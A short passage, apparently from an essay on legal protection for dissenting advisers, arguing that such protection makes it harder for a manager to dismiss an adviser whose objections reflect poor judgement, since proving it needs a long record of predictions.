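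Protection also makes it harder to replace a bad adviser. A manager who wants to dismiss someone for objecting to nearly everything has to work out whether the adviser's judgement is poor or just unwelcome, and then prove to a court that it is poor. The company's best evidence would be a record of the adviser's predictions and what happened afterwards. For rare disasters, such a record could take many years to build.
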